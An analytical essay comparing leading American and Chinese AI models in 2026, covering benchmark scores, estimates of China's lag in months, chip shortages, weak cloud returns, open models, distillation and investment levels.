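By late November the top American model was a new one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and so was the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, but the gap was again 39 points, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Twenty-one models ranked above K3. The gap was wider on Arena's ranking of agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps.

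| Test | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, text, November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 |
| Arena, web page design, November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | Qwen4-Max, 1,751 |
| Arena, agents (net improvement), November | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.4% | Qwen4-Max, 7.3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 |
| GDPx, November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | 10.1% at most |

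Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November and said the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 on coding tests, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Chinese models do best in video, where ByteDance and Alibaba held fifth to seventh place in Arena's ranking.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

According to The Economist's article in Hindustan Times, K3 has 95% of the ability of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and costs 70% less. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) got similar results in July, when K3 scored within three points of Fable 5 and cost $0.94 per task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5.

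The saving depends heavily on which American model K3 is compared with. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04 per task, so K3 was slightly weaker than Sol and only about 10% cheaper. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba unveils biggest AI model as DeepSeek sets new low-cost benchmark* reports that the firm's August estimates showed a larger saving, at $0.86 a test for K3 against $1.86 for Sol. But by November K3's list price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens was higher than the $2 and $10 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

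K3's performance also varied widely by task. It took first place in web page design, ahead of Fable 5, but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

British and American government institutes found K3 similarly weak at hacking. On a test with 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control in 20 cases and K3 in none. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers would not get the same results from those models.

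### How a small gap in scores can hide a large one

The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from school examinations that separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, its chance of success is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 had roughly 13 times DeepSeek's odds. The next table applies that ratio to three tasks.

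| Task | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 97% | 99.8% | 3 |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Hard | 5% | 41% | 36 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the scores are almost equal on the easy task because neither model can score above 100%. CAISI's results followed this pattern. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

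A second weakness of public tests is that developers can train their models on the questions or on very similar ones. V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing any scores.

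Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October and moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open (downloadable) one grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). A comparison like The Economist's would now put Kimi K3.1 Pro at 79% of the leader's score instead of about 95%. The firm also gave more weight to agent tasks, so the private questions and hidden answers do not account for the whole change.

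K3.1 Pro still came first on one part of the new index, a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls that test saturated, meaning that the top models score too high for it to separate them. The paper's own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and even GPT-6.2 Astra fails four-fifths of them. All the Chinese models ranked below Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 10.1%, so the best of them scored at most about half as high as Astra.

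### How many months behind

Researchers often express the gap as a lag, the time since an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. CAISI, Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have all published estimates, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports UK AISI's. Two blog posts from July, scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, estimate Kimi K3's lag. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen (2026) reports a shorter estimate from an Alibaba Cloud executive.

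| Source | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI, in NDTV | Leading open models, mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Mowshowitz | Kimi K3 | At least 4, probably 6 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 |
| Alibaba Cloud executive, in Shen | Chinese models, June 2026 | About 3 (100 days) |
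| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 |

A reasonable middle estimate is that Chinese models lag American ones by about six months. The shortest estimate comes from an index that Artificial Analysis has since replaced, and the next shortest from a company that sells Chinese models. The Chinese blog FuneralAI, which is enthusiastic about Chinese models, also put the lag at four to six months in September. The same post, translated in ChinaTalk's *Open Models are the United Front of AI*, described K3 as a full generation behind Fable 5. Most of these estimates predate the American models released in November.

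A shorter lag doesn't always mean a smaller gap in ability. Epoch AI found that the best open models in 2026 were four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index. Leading models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would take about seven months to gain 8 points. The lag was only four months because the leading models had recently improved faster. UK AISI estimated a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, and this faster improvement may explain part of the fall since then.

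The lag also compares Chinese models with earlier US models, so it does not measure how long China will need to catch up with the latest ones. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, in March 2027. That gap of 11 months is about twice K3's lag.

### The chip shortage

Tencent's capex dipped in 2025, which is good evidence that a lack of chips has held spending down. Rhodium Group contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad. Both companies sell AI in the same weak market, so poor demand can't easily explain why only Tencent's spending fell. Spending then jumped as chips became easier to get. China's AI capex grew 33% in 2025, and Rhodium expects it to double this year, with more chips from SMIC and shipments of Nvidia's H200 from August.

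Customers are waiting for computing power too. The Economist reported that some clips from ByteDance's video model took ten hours to process, that some services from Zhipu and Alibaba's cloud division sold out within minutes, and that K3 had a long waiting list. These companies clearly could have used more chips, though queues can also form because prices are too low. Tencent and Alibaba warned in November that the new American rule on remote access would slow their AI growth, according to Stan.

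American policy is only part of the reason. Chinese regulators have discouraged companies from buying weaker Nvidia chips, and at times blocked their import, to create a market for domestic chips. Huawei and SMIC can't quickly fill the gap, because export controls also limit the chipmaking machines they can buy.

An essay by China's Jinduan Research Institute, in ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, calls the export controls an excuse. It notes that Tencent spent 168.1 billion yuan on share buybacks, dividends and debt repayments in 2024, more than twice its capex. But a company that can't buy chips would also have cash left over. Tencent's later behaviour also counts against the essay, because once the company could get more computing power, it spent so much that its free cash flow turned negative.

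The essay's older figures are stronger evidence against the chip explanation. In 2020, two years before Washington barred the sale of advanced AI chips to China, seven Chinese internet companies already spent only a sixth as much on capex as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. By 2024 the ratio had fallen to a tenth. The controls therefore can't have created the gap, though they may have widened it. The comparison leaves out ByteDance, so it exaggerates the gap in both years.

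Some people also point to models that do well without American hardware. *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open models in June while running on Huawei chips. This shows that Huawei's chips are good enough for a strong model, but not that Huawei can make enough of them for every company that wants to buy.

### Weak returns

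Chinese companies also have less to gain from building data centres. China accounts for a tenth of the world's cloud sales, according to Reuters' *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025). Analysts expected Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses each to sell more than $100 billion that financial year, compared with $21 billion for Alibaba's. They also expected Alibaba's cloud profit margin to reach only 9.2% in 2027, less than a quarter of Amazon's.

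Price wars are one reason for the thin margins. Alibaba has cut the price of one model by 97%, and ByteDance the prices of its Doubao models by up to 63%. Chinese businesses also have small IT budgets, which come to less than a tenth of what American firms spend on software, according to The Economist, although China's economy is two-thirds the size of America's. Caixin Global reports that lower wages give Chinese employers less reason to replace workers with AI.

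Investors reinforced this caution. Until recently, they rewarded American companies for ambitious AI plans but were more likely to punish Chinese companies for them. The two countries' companies also have different goals. Dozens of American firms are thought to be pursuing artificial general intelligence, AI that could outdo people at most intellectual tasks, while a Shanghai AI association official counted fewer than ten in China. A company that wants to put useful software into factories needs less computing power than one trying to build the world's most capable model.

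The evidence on slow adoption is weaker. The Jinduan essay puts the share of Chinese companies using AI at no more than 15%, compared with 78% in America. Jeff Ding, who translated it, traced the American figure to McKinsey but could not find a source for the Chinese one. *China is leading the AI Supercycle* (IT-Online, 2026) cites IDC as reporting that over 60% of leading Chinese enterprises have built generative AI into their core business. Leading enterprises are not typical, but 15% looks too low.

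IDC's other figures suggest that the problem is low prices. IDC expects Chinese services that sell access to models to process 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and earn about 18.6 billion yuan, which is 0.47 yuan, or 7 cents, per million tokens. Reuters gave OpenAI's price for GPT-5 as $5.63 per million, averaging input and output. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is average revenue and the second is a list price, but that can't explain an eightyfold difference.

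Low returns explain Chinese companies' investment before 2025 better than their investment in 2026. Their models still earn little and their cash flow has worsened, yet they are doubling their investment. They have evidently decided to accept poor returns for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared the companies to someone on a treadmill that keeps speeding up.

### Cheaper methods, open models and distillation

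Scarce chips and poor returns can't explain why Chinese models are so good. If computing power alone determined ability, the models would lag American ones by much more than six months. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a country with an eighth of America's computing power is about two and a quarter years behind in hardware.

Chinese models come close on less money partly because national totals include far more than the training of leading models. Data centres also serve customers, run advertising systems and hold spare capacity for future demand. Training the very large model that DeepSeek's founder described would take about $3.1 billion of Nvidia chips, only 2% of China's AI capex this year. A country can therefore train a few strong models on a small budget and still lack the machines to serve everyone who wants to use them. Chinese labs also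 rent Nvidia chips abroad for training.

Better methods also help. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters split among 896 "expert" networks but uses only 16 of those networks for any request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. Moonshot says its design changes make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous Kimi at turning extra computing and data into ability. K3 is also among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run faster, a skill that matters most to a company short of chips.

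But American labs can save money in the same ways. CAISI compared the cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability, on seven tests. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. On GDPx, OpenAI's models performed best at nearly every price, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was ahead only at the lowest prices. Chinese models often look cheap because people compare them with the most powerful and expensive American ones.

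Publishing models openly spreads these improvements among Chinese labs, so each has less to discover for itself. It also moves some of the cost to other countries. When an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on servers in America, the servers count as American capex. The amount could be large, since Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis, though not all of them are for Chinese models. This saving may shrink, because Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed.

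The most disputed explanation is distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. A Chinese lab that does this with an American model benefits from some of the money the American lab spent. Anthropic has reported several times that it traced such activity to Chinese labs, but nobody outside those labs knows how much it helped.

scaling01 looked for signs of it in the test results. Since the autumn of 2025 Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less computing power. Distillation could explain that, but scaling01 also lists more innocent reasons: following a known path is easier than finding one, labs can train for popular public tests, and the comparison used the two fastest-improving Chinese labs.

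Mowshowitz thinks Moonshot probably distilled Fable 5, but that this far from fully explains K3's performance, because K3's score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend. If K3 owed most of its strength to Fable 5, which was released only weeks earlier, it should have scored above the trend. This doesn't rule out steady copying from earlier American models, which could have raised the trend itself.

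Distillation as an explanation fits the fact that every leading model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, but it fits less well with K3's first place in web page design. Distillation probably shortens Chinese models' lag modestly, and the lag should grow if American labs find ways to prevent distillation.

### Underinvestment, thrift or bubble

Caixin Global's commentary argues that China invests too little in AI. The companies that build AI keep only a small part of the large benefits it brings to the whole economy, so private investors supply less money than would be best for society. In America, a stock market bubble makes up the difference. China has no such bubble, so the commentary recommends that the state and the banks pay for computing centres, even though they will waste some of the money.

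If this view is right, China's lag will grow as America's new data centres come into use, though state spending will slow that growth. The lag has not grown so far, although the newer and harder tests show a larger gap than The Economist's comparison did. State money may also not reach the labs, since Rhodium expects it to go mainly to chips. That is probably sensible while chips are scarcer than buildings.

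The CF40 team's estimate that China spends a quarter as much as America on AI makes the shortfall look smaller, but it does not refute Caixin Global's commentary. The commentary's argument depends on the difference between private and public benefits, and a country could spend too little however its spending compares with another's.

The Economist saw the low spending more favourably, as a sign that China gets more for its money and that its models should stay close to American ones even if the spending gap persists. The wider measure matters most here, because the article set K3's performance against Chinese investment of less than a tenth of America's. If the true figure is between a fifth and a quarter, China gets only about half as much for its money as that comparison implied. The Economist anticipated part of this correction, noting that Chinese firms may spend money on getting more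 from inferior chips, which would not appear in capex. It also warned that China may have too few data centres to profit from its best models.

Others think America is the unusual country, because its companies may be building more than customers will ever pay for. Investors have begun to worry, and Nvidia's shares fell sharply in July on news that it might underwrite $250 billion of a data centre for OpenAI. If there is a bubble, American companies will cut their spending and write off some of what they built. Reuters expected China to suffer less from such a crash because it has invested less. But China also sells equipment for the American boom. According to Investor.bg's *AI е двигателят, който предпазва китайската икономика от твърдо кацане*, Julian Evans-Pritchard of Capital Economics warned that China's economy could be vulnerable if the investment stopped.

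The CF40 estimate can't show whether there is a bubble, because it counts spending and not what customers pay for. But a bubble would change what the estimate means. If a quarter of America's $840 billion were wasted, China's useful spending would be 35% of America's, provided that China wasted none of its own $220 billion. That assumption is hard to defend, because more than a quarter of China's data-centre racks are already empty.
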